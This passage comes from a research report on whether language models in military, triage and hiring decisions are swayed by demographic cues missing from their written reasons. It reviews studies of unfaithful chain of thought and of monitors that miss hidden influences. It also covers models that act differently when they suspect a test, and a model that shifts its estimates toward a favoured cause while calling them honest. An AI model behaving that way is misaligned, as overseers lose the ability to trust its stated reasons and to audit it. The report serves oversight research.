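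*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) applied KillBench's paired design to a simulated disaster in which models allocate scarce hospital beds. Each of 2,304 pairs matched two patients with the same condition who differed in nationality, religion, body type or a detail such as phone brand. In half the runs, one copy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, assessed patients, allocated beds and audited its own work. In the other half, nine copies divided up these tasks.

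The two patients fared differently in 6.9% of the pairs with a single model and in 6.1% with the team, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Arslan counts every unequal pair as bias, but some could result from the shortage of beds or from chance. The study had no pairs of identical patients to show how often that happens.

No agent flagged 21 of the 70 unequal pairs that the team produced. Most of these 21 came from runs in which the auditors could review only one case at a time. In those runs, the auditors reviewed 21 of the 32 unequal pairs and caught 18. When they could review everything, they caught 31 of 38. They caught a similar share of the pairs they reviewed in both conditions, so the limited runs missed more mainly because about a third of the unequal pairs went unreviewed.

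Arslan then let the auditors start with refusals of a bed and decisions whose rationale named a protected attribute, and the share of unequal pairs they reviewed rose from 66% to 92%. That order would do little to help reviewers find the effects of an unstated cue, because the rationale would not name it. In targeting, the counterpart of a refused bed would be a nomination, and a reviewer who receives only nominations could not use that criterion to decide which to read first.

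### Simulated wars

Most military experiments do not involve decisions about individuals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated an air war among six invented nations, with one model playing all six. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded. Each run lasted 14 turns, and each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. These included messages, cyber operations, and strikes on air bases, power stations, hospitals and refugee camps. Each model completed 30 runs, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

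Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian sites per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. These are small shares of the up to 252 actions the six nations could take between them, but Llama struck at least one civilian site in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate an expected death toll for each strike on a civilian or dual-use site (one with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station). The average expected toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

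The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini chose to strike dual-use sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations per model and region, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Drinkall says that a sound test of regional bias needs more runs. The menu of 30 actions may also have influenced the totals, because half of them were strikes.

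These simulations don't specify anyone's age, sex or name. Drinkall also kept the nations anonymous so that the models would not act on the reputations of real ones. The models wrote out private reasoning before each move, but Drinkall left to future work both the analysis of that reasoning and the study of any targeting bias related to race, culture or religion.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, did analyze what models wrote, though for a different purpose. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and had nine models recommend a course of action. Some scenarios contained a legal obstacle, such as human shields or a protected site, and the researchers scored whether the recommendation was lawful and what share of the applicable legal limits the model mentioned. Small models designed to run on battlefield hardware recommended unlawful actions in almost 70% of cases,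 while the leading commercial models mostly complied with the law. Asking models to reason in writing reduced violations.

That score increases when a model mentions a rule, but it doesn't measure what influenced the model's answer. A model could cite the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, get full marks, and still have counted the subject's age against him. Li and colleagues could not have detected this with their scenarios, because they replaced the names of people and countries with generic labels to protect sensitive information.

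Country names are the one identity cue that researchers have examined closely in security tasks. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested four models on 722 UN Security Council records. Compared with the actual votes and other reference points, the models overstated opposition from China and Russia and support from Britain, France and the United States. In one test, the researchers falsely told the models that an adopted resolution had been vetoed and asked which permanent member had probably cast the veto. The models tended to name Russia.

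Choi and colleagues count this as bias, because no permanent member had voted against any of those resolutions. But a model told to assume a veto could reasonably guess Russia, which has cast the most vetoes. As with young men and fighters, an association can be accurate on average and still mislead about a particular case, though with countries a researcher can at least check the average against a public voting record.

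### The missing military test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have changed a person's age, sex or ethnicity in a military file and then checked whether the model's rationale cited the change. Armed forces or their contractors may have run such tests in secret. Shoker and Dorsey argue more broadly that tests rarely examine these models' known weaknesses where the consequences are greatest.

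Any conclusion about unstated cues in target nominations must therefore combine separate findings. The dispatch audit shows that personal details can change a current model's judgment of danger, and the hiring and loan experiments show that models often leave such details out of their reasoning. It is reasonable to expect both effects in the same nomination, but this is an inference, since a model can omit a cue from its reasoning in one task and mention it in another.

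The best-supported expectation is that cues will matter most when the facts are ambiguous. The reason is the one that kept flips rare in the experiment with professors and nurses, where the model was already nearly certain of most answers. Suppose that describing the subject as a young man adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a nomination, about as much as the subject's sex did there. Here is what that does to three invented files:

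| Evidence in the file | Chance of nomination without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 2% | 3% |
| Calls to a courier and two border trips | 50% | 62% |
| Video of the subject firing a mortar at soldiers | 98% | 99% |

The cue is equally strong in every row, but it moves the middle file by 12 points and the mortar file by less than one. The near-zero shift for violence in progress may therefore mean only that the other evidence had already determined the answer.

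Wars against armed groups produce many files like the one in the middle row, in which every item has an innocent explanation. The convoy in Uruzgan would have been such a case. If models treat nominations as they treated the 911 calls, the cue would most affect assessments of the people a reviewer knows least about.

Ambiguity does not guarantee an effect, however. Mentioning that the suspect was Black barely changed the average priority of the stolen bicycle call, which was one of the nine less clear calls. The dispatch rules may also have made the violent calls unusually easy, because the definition of DELTA mentions crimes in progress and the models only had to match the words. Instructions for target nomination might not be so explicit, in which case a cue could affect the decision even when the evidence is fairly strong.

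It is easier to predict where the effect will appear than whether it will raise or lower a rating. A religious sign raised the priority of one call and lowered that of another, sometimes in the same model, so these experiments do not show that today's models would rate young Muslim men as more dangerous in a military file.

| Experiment | Main figures | Did it vary a personal cue? | Did it check the reasons? |
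|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, doorbell video | Police recommended in 12 to 43% of videos without a crime | No, it compared different real videos | It compared their wording only |
| Guey and colleagues, 911 calls | Shift of 0.015 of a level for violence in progress, 0.207 for other calls | Yes: religious signs, sex, race | No, answers were one word |
| White Circle, one of four people | Person without a phone picked at 3.3 times the even share by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes: nationality, religion, body type, phone and others | Partly, it found that "random" choices were not random |
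| Arslan, hospital beds | 6 to 7% of pairs treated differently | Yes: nationality, religion, body type, phone and others | Auditors reviewed decisions, but nobody counted unstated cues |
| Drinkall, simulated air war | 0.90 to 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation | No, only the region | No, it collected the reasoning for later |
| Li and colleagues, 136 battle scenarios | Almost 70% unlawful recommendations from small models | No, people and countries were anonymous | Only for mentions of legal limits |
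| Choi and colleagues, Security Council | Models too critical of China and Russia on 722 records | No, only countries | No |

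## Why does the cue stay out of the written reasons?

Researchers have looked for the causes of this silence in hiring, medical diagnosis, exam questions and everyday choices, but apparently not in target nominations. Their work points to four explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model:

- The cue changes how much weight the model gives to neutral facts, so everything it writes is true.
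- The model works out who the person is internally and never writes it down.
- Training has discouraged models from mentioning a person's group more than from using it.
- The chain of thought mentions the cue, but the rationale omits it.

An officer could find the cue by reading the chain of thought in the last case, but it may not appear there in the other three.

### How a cue can act through true facts

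Suppose a model's tendency to nominate someone is a sum on the log-odds scale. Every file starts at −2, a 12% chance of nomination, and each piece of evidence adds something:

log-odds = −2 + *w*(calls) + *w*(trips)

For the man of 25, the calls to the courier add 1.5 and the border trips add 1. Subtracting 2 gives log-odds of +0.5, or a 62% chance. For the woman of 60, the same calls add 1 and the same trips add 0.5, which gives −0.5, or 38%, after the same subtraction. Age and sex affected the result only by changing the weights, which a rationale doesn't normally state. This pattern fits the loan decisions in which the same income looked strong for one applicant and suspicious for another.

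The most careful evidence for it comes from medicine. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 details about each patient. They had the model reason through each case up to 2,000 times with and without the sentence that gave the patient's sex, and compared how often it reached the correct diagnosis. If *p*₁ is that rate with the sentence and *p*₀ the rate without it, then at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the correct answers depended on the sentence. For a model that was right 50% of the time with it and 40% without it, that is at least 20% of the correct answers.

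For one model, Qwen3-8B, the average was 19% in the cases where the patient's sex had a clear effect. Yet the model almost never used the patient's sex in its written reasoning, not counting times when it simply repeated it from the file. Bürger and colleagues kept only cases that the model almost never got right without reasoning, which ruled out the possibility that it had decided on the diagnosis beforehand and written the reasoning to fit.

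They also tested when the patient's sex influenced the answer. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, kept it fixed up to the point where the model had settled on an answer, and then added the sentence that stated the sex. This produced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come earlier, while the model was reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues do not know how the patient's sex affected the model's output, but they list three possibilities. It may have slightly influenced many steps. Normal ranges for some laboratory values may also differ between men and women, so the model could have treated the same number as high for one patient and normal for another without explaining why. A model would be doing something similar if it treated eleven calls in a month as a lot for one person and ordinary for another. The third possibility is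 that the model reasoned about the patient's sex internally and did not write it down.

The drift is visible in the text in one experiment from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other, but still asked for the most accurate number. The threshold was the model's own median estimate from runs that didn't mention a donation, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time.

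In one run, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of the number of giraffe spots stayed below 40 million. It first calculated 54 million, then lowered the number of spots per giraffe from 450 to 400, 350 and finally 300, which brought the total to 36 million. Along the way it wrote that it should ignore the bet, and it called 48 million its "honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". A reader checking any one of the four spot counts would find little to object to. Across all nine questions, a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, shifted its estimates during the reasoning in the direction that helped the good cause.

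Betley and colleagues measured bias as 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their estimates were on that side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often wrote that they were adjusting their estimates to help the good cause, while the Claude models mostly wrote that their estimates were honest. Betley and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking, because they developed the tasks mainly on Claude models, and a low score may only reflect a weaker preference about the donation.

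A model can also use true sources selectively. When a user asked for research on whether having an interesting job matters, every Claude model tested described the literature as more favorable to changing jobs if the user had an offer from Anthropic than if the user already worked there.

These experiments concern outcomes and companies that a model favors, and a model's reaction to a suspect's age might work differently. But they show that a series of individually reasonable judgments can lean one way even when a reviewer would not mark any step as wrong.

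### What a model registers without writing it down

A model can still infer a person's demographic group from a file after names and stated demographics are removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested open-weight models on résumés without identifying details, and they identified the person's demographic group about 76% of the time. Every model was right every time when the remaining clues were strong, but success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faintest. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 9B identified gender correctly 87% of the time and race up to 95% of the time, with errors concentrated among less common names.

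Both experiments asked the models to identify the group, so they show that models can do this when asked. A model assessing a threat might never use that ability. To find out whether it does, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a pattern of activations that separates sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They treated its strength as a measure of how expert the model takes the user to be. Artificially strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the models' hiring decisions. Weakening it in Gemma 2 9B cut the share of candidates the model would hire from 78% to 53%.

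Fuentes and Mueller report that stating a user's gender, race or income shifted the internal pattern even when the models' answers looked the same for everyone. If that is right, a test of answers alone would miss an association that could affect other decisions. But according to the caption of their main chart, there were no significant differences by race or gender, and they tested only three small models. Nobody has published a comparable search for an internal measure of how dangerous a model judges a person to be.

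*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations during reasoning whether it would choose a stereotyped answer about gender. Most succeeded, except in the models' earliest layers. However, the probes may have detected an answer that was already forming, so their success does not show that gender caused it.

Changing the activations is a better test of cause. When Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representation of race, the racial gap in their hiring experiment shrank, although the models had not cited race. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found individual neurons that responded to stated or implied race and ethnicity, but reversing the signs of the most active ones did not stop the biased behavior. The information may be spread across too many neurons for such an edit to remove it. Together, these results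 make it likely that a representation of race can change a decision without appearing in the written reasons, at least in hiring.

### Whether training suppresses the mention more than the use

Developers train models partly by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. A rater can mark down "I would nominate him because he is a young man", but will see nothing wrong with a response that cites only his call to a courier and his border crossing, because the rater has no second file to compare. Betley and colleagues point out that this makes such influence hard to train away. Such training would therefore change the stated reasons more than the decision.

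The closest thing to a direct test used OLMo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published versions from several stages of training. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave four of these versions 100 hard exam questions, each with a wrong answer planted as a hint. They measured how often each version followed the hint and, when it did, how often its reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint.

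| Training stage | Following the hint | Leaving it unacknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | Most often | Least often |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | Less often | More often |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Less often again | No clear improvement |

After the first of these stages, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was giving in to the hint. After the second, it was more likely to argue for the hinted answer and present the argument as its own reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues call this a slight increase in unfaithfulness and do not claim that it holds for other models. Their cue was a planted answer, not a demographic detail. No published study seems to follow a demographic cue through the stages of training to see whether the model stops mentioning the cue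 before the cue stops affecting its answers.

Instructions can also keep a cue out of the written reasons while it still affects the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and had the user mention an irrelevant detail in passing. The detail changed 31 to 53% of choices, depending on the model. A monitor (another language model that reads the reasoning) was told which detail to look for, but found its influence in only 16% of the changed choices. When Duzan and Stickland told the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing, the detail changed almost as many choices as before, but the monitor found its influence in only 5% of the changed choices.

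In a hiring task, where models rated résumés from 1 to 10, a similar instruction cut detection from 46% to 9%. That drop is harder to interpret because the researchers determined which details had a significant effect separately for each condition, so the two figures cover different cases. Some models also mentioned the detail but dismissed it. An agency that told a model to set aside a suspect's background might get explanations that mention it less and nearly the same nominations, although nobody has tested this on threat files.

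Bias in a model's reasoning can differ from bias in its answers without any such instruction. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in five models on questions designed to bring out stereotypes. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, so a model with fair-looking reasoning could still give biased answers. The study used another language model to identify biased reasoning, which adds some error to the comparison.

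Pressure against sensitive words cannot explain every omission. In the thyroid experiment, the other detail that Qwen3-8B used but did not mention was a note about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The note influenced at least 24% of correct diagnoses in the cases where it had a clear effect. Developers have no obvious reason to discourage a model from mentioning a hormone.

### What the rationale omits

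*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest.

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the chain of thought with the user-visible answer in 10,506 responses where the model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint.

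| Where the response mentioned the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Two-thirds of these responses did not mention the hint in the answer, and about one in eight did not mention it in either the answer or the chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which acknowledged hints most often in its reasoning, left them out of 92.5% of its answers after mentioning them there. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the smallest gap, at 19.6%. The openness of a model's reasoning would therefore be a poor guide to the openness of its written rationales.

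How often models mentioned a hint in their answers depended on the hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the chain of thought and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they used leaked information, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought 62.7% of the time. This fits the idea that training discourages models from giving users reasons that look improper, and models might treat a suspect's ethnicity like the leaked information. But the hint they most often mentioned only in the chain of thought (72.2%) encouraged them to stay consistent with an earlier answer, which isn't especially improper.

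These percentages are approximate. Young searched for keywords, so the word "source" or "pattern" could count as a mention even if it had nothing to do with the hint. A model could also mention the hint without relying on it, and some models would have chosen the hinted wrong answer without the hint. The other study used language models as judges. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

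An officer may not be able to read the original chain of thought either. Duzan and Stickland note that Anthropic's programming interface returned only a summary of the reasoning for Claude 4.5 models. Summaries can mislead by disclosing more than the original reasoning did, as Betley and colleagues found when they compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8. The summaries sometimes attributed an estimate to the donation threshold when the original did not, and sometimes left out the model's assurances of honesty.

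### Why hint tests are becoming less informative

A hint test can show whether a model's reasoning leaves out a hint's influence only when the hint changes the answer. If a hint changes five of a model's 500 answers, those five are too few to show that the model is generally open about what influences it, even if its reasoning acknowledges the hint every time. One or two may also have changed by chance. Betley and colleagues report that many recent models ignore planted hints, so the tests often have little to measure. In their experiment, most models recognized the note about the donation as an attempt at manipulation, and many were swayed by it anyway.

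Some recent models still follow hints without saying so. Dhoot and colleagues placed a wrong answer in the text surrounding a question and measured how often each of 11 models chose it without acknowledging the hint. They then subtracted how often the model chose that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5.

Even a model that ignores every hint could be swayed by a suspect's age, which does not look like a trick. Duzan and Stickland also found that the influence of casual details was harder to catch than that of open instructions. The monitor caught 16% of the changed choices when the user only mentioned a detail, but 62% when the user told the model to act on the detail and hide having done so, because the model kept mentioning the instruction in its reasoning. A monitor might therefore catch a model that someone had secretly told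 to suspect young men more easily than one that did so unprompted.

### Whether written reasoning is necessary

The best argument for trusting the chain of thought is that some problems are too hard to solve without it. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and can do only limited computation for each one. A model that needs more steps has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor can read them. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with experiments on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the main experiment on their 11 models.

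Dhoot and colleagues compared the plain hint with a complex one, in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem to learn the suggested answer. For most models, the rate of following the complex hint without acknowledging it fell almost to the level seen with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but nearly always wrote that it was doing so. The models also tended to write out their reasoning for hints they could have decoded without it, and the rate of unacknowledged following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. The researchers take this as support for monitoring current models, but add that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't solve them.

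Written reasoning is much more useful for detecting plans that take effort, such as sabotaging a complicated program, than for detecting a reaction to "a man of about 25". A model can react to those words without intermediate steps, just as it can read a plainly stated hint. Working out which accounts belong to the same person could take pages of reasoning, but those pages would show how the model linked the accounts without showing how it interpreted his age.

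The thyroid experiment supports this. Qwen3-8B needed written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but the patient's sex could influence that reasoning without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become reliable only when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the cue itself. They tested models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the rates may differ in other models, but larger models can generally do more reasoning without writing it down.

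Some cues in an intelligence file do take work to find. Suppose nothing states a man's religion, but one report links his phone to an address, another links the address to a charity, and a third links the charity to a mosque. Duzan and Stickland tested chains like this with everyday choices. They replaced a plain statement about an airline's labor violations with a series of facts about its owners and contractors, scattered through the prompt. The monitor's detection of changed choices rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write out their reasoning once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. Intelligence files usually give a subject's name, age and sex directly, and written reasoning is least likely to reveal the influence of cues like these.

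### The trend in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing and why. The card also reported that Astra could complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. The argument from necessity no longer applies to those tasks.

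Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Press reports attributed the change in Astra to a looped design that lets the model do more computation before it writes. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this explanation.

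OpenAI's disclosure has limits as evidence about unstated cues. Its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. A model that reacts to a suspect's age without mentioning it is not evading anyone, so these tests could miss the problem entirely. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reported that it is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. Palantir's technology chief said that OpenAI's models were among those that had replaced Claude in Maven, but that does not show that Astra is one of them.

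Davies and Bearman want developers to report five measures of how well monitoring works, including how faithfully the chain of thought reflects the model's computation and whether qualified outsiders can read it in full. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported all five, but no single company had. The published results come mostly from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat without access to the original reasoning.

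## Do test results hold once the model is in use?

A model that shows no difference by age across the 1,000 pairs of threat files in the worked example could still treat young men differently once an army starts using it. Some models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, and real files contain clues to who a person is that test files may lack. In the hiring experiments, adding just a company's name and careers page produced gaps that bare prompts had not shown.

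### Telling a model about the test

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 language models play a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Each scenario described five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times in each of the 32 scenarios. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the top of the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 judgments.

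The sentence cut average willingness by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in all 20 models, and it fell most in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 26.8 to almost zero.

Adding the sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. This was mostly because the arguments for war lost influence. Chupilkin measured each effect in standard deviations, because the scores varied much less with the sentence. The effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30, while the effect of civilian victims rose from 0.81 to 0.88, a change that could be chance.

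This experiment is about wars, and nobody appears to have repeated it with files on individuals. If models reacted similarly to those files, a test could hide an age effect because the model gives age less weight during the test than in ordinary work, or because it nominates so few people that any gap between ages would be small. If half the test subjects are 25, half are 60 and the model nominates 1% of them all, the nomination rates for the two ages can differ by at most two percentage points.

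Chupilkin notes that one blunt sentence cannot show whether "tested", "alignment" or "human values" caused the change, and the sentence may have worked as an instruction to be humane. A more neutral note had a similar effect in the giraffe experiment by Betley and colleagues. Telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behavior greatly reduced their tendency to favor the good cause. The tendency almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates tilted the other way.

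Chupilkin recommends that testers vary the announcement like any other part of the prompt. Someone testing threat files could run every pair once with the announcement and once without it. If the age gap differed, the run without the announcement would be the better guide to ordinary use.

### Tests that a model recognizes on its own

Testers rarely tell a model that it is being tested, but it may infer this. Models seldom write that they suspect a test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), fewer than 5% of responses from 11 of the 15 models treated the task as a test. Such counts can be too low. Betley and colleagues found signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's original reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries. A model can also react to a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized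 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in program code) only during evaluations. It sometimes added them without writing anything about an evaluation.

It is unclear how much recognizing a test changes a model's answers, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's written remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, at least in open-weight reasoning models. Schoen and colleagues found that such remarks made models less likely to act covertly. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), detecting a test and behaving differently because of it are only weakly linked. So a tester who learns that a model recognized the test can neither rely on the result nor conclude that it is wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting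 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model for this reason.

### Comparing people side by side

A model should recognize a bias test most easily when it sees several people who are identical except for one detail. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among four people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the four requests differed only in a name that signaled race, the typical model always gave each person $2,500. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving the four people different stories and rotating the names through the stories. After this change, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the average gap between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

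Part of that rise may be noise. As in the police dispatch audit, the average ignores the direction of each gap, and four different stories produce more random variation than four identical ones. Equal shares are also the right answer for identical requests, as Lukk acknowledges.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used names in the same way in hiring, lending and medical triage, with five newer models and 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so disguise does not always uncover a bias. Names were their only signal of race and sex, and in the ranking tests only the hiring data rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported.

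The tests confirmed that the obvious form of the comparison reveals little. When four candidates differed only in a name that signaled race, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked later about the purpose of the request, the models called it a fairness test in 89% of cases. But they did the same when the four candidates shared a race and differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. A tie may just mean that the files were otherwise identical and the model was allowed to rank them equally.

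To disguise a comparison of threat files, a tester could take four files with different evidence, A to D, and rotate four descriptions of the subject through them:

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | A, man of 25 | B, man of 60 | C, woman of 25 | D, woman of 60 |
| List 2 | B, woman of 25 | A, woman of 60 | D, man of 25 | C, man of 60 |
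| List 3 | C, woman of 60 | D, woman of 25 | A, man of 60 | B, man of 25 |
| List 4 | D, man of 60 | C, man of 25 | B, woman of 60 | A, woman of 25 |

Each description appears once with each file and once in each position, so differences in evidence and order cancel when the tester averages the ranks. Order did affect the rankings in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, where the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. That is about twice the largest demographic effect they measured in those rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

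This disguise leaves the tester without counterfactual pairs, because the other three people on each list change as well. The tester therefore can't tell which answers changed because of the subject's age, or check whether the model's reasons for those answers cite age. To measure the citation rate, the tester still has to give the model files one at a time.

Finding no bias also means little unless the test could have detected it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero, so a real bias of that size could have gone unnoticed. A tester of threat files could do the same by switching some answers from no to yes for the younger men and reporting the smallest planted gap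 that the analysis reliably detects. The files should also include unclear cases, because Guey and colleagues found that personal details mattered most in those.

### Stated and inferred identity

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested whether models treat people differently when they have to infer who those people are. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. Human raters had marked which of the two options was better for the person described, in this case the friend. Each model first decided without information about that person's identity, then decided again in two conditions. In one, the prompt stated the person's gender and race or religion. In the other, the model had to work them out from a logic puzzle with clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian."

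Shafiei and colleagues counted how often learning the person's identity changed a decision from favorable to unfavorable, and the reverse. Hiding the label behind the hardest puzzles raised the rate of unfavorable switches by 4.4 percentage points, from about 10% to 15%, but raised the rate of favorable switches by only 0.9 points. The models solved nearly all the puzzles, so errors in identifying the person do not explain the difference.

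However, the models became harsher toward almost everyone. A group's net score is the rate of switches in its favor minus the rate of switches against it. On average, hiding the label lowered this score by 2.9 points for white people, 3.1 for Muslims and 5.0 for Hispanic people. The gap between white people and Muslims therefore barely changed, while the gap between white and Hispanic people widened. A test that only compared groups would not have detected most of this drop.

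Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the leading models shifted least and small open-weight models most, but the pattern is loose. The net score fell by 10.6 points for Qwen3 VL 8B and 7.8 for Ministral 8B, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. However, it fell by 5.9 points for Grok 4.1 and only 1.1 for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It rose for three models, including GPT-4o, which gained 4.0 points.

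Some of the shift comes from the effort of solving a puzzle. To measure this, Shafiei and colleagues wrote puzzles about favorite numbers and letters and conveyed each person's identity through a first name instead. In three small models, these puzzles reproduced 85 to 100% of the original shift. In DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash they reproduced 19% and 33%, which the researchers take as evidence that the missing label caused most of the shift in those two. That reading is doubtful because a first name is not a label either, so a model that became harsher whenever the label was missing should have become harsher here too.

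When names alone replaced the labels, without any puzzle, the net score fell in nine of the 14 models and rose in five. Gemini 3 Flash went from 11.4 points in people's favor to 17.5 against them.

Intelligence files resemble the unlabeled conditions more than the labeled one, since a reader often has to infer a subject's religion or ethnicity from details such as a name or a mosque. An army that tested its model by swapping "a Muslim man" for "a Christian man" would be testing the labeled condition, in which models in this experiment gave kinder responses. In one respect, files are closer to the names than to the puzzles, since a model can guess a religion directly from a first name. The experiment's everyday dilemmas are also very different from threat assessment, where the shift might be smaller or reversed. A tester could check by writing each pair twice, once with the group stated and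 once with only the details that imply it, and comparing the gap between the paired results in each version.

An older experiment suggests that models often treat people more favorably when their identity is labeled. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decide on 70 kinds of request, including parole and security clearance. Labels generally changed the answers more than names did, mostly in favor of women, younger people and African Americans. For GPT-4o in English, the label "African-American" raised the log-odds of a yes by 0.33 compared with "European-American", and typical names raised them by 0.16. Names sometimes had the larger effect. For example, Moroccan names raised GPT-4o's log-odds by 0.21, while the label had almost no effect.

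### Different signals of the same group

Different cues for the same group can also lead to opposite results. In eight of the nine task-model combinations in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, two ways of signaling race led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group the model favored, and the same was true of gender. The cues in these prompts described the user asking for advice, not a third person the model was judging, so the inconsistency might be greater or smaller in a file about a suspect.

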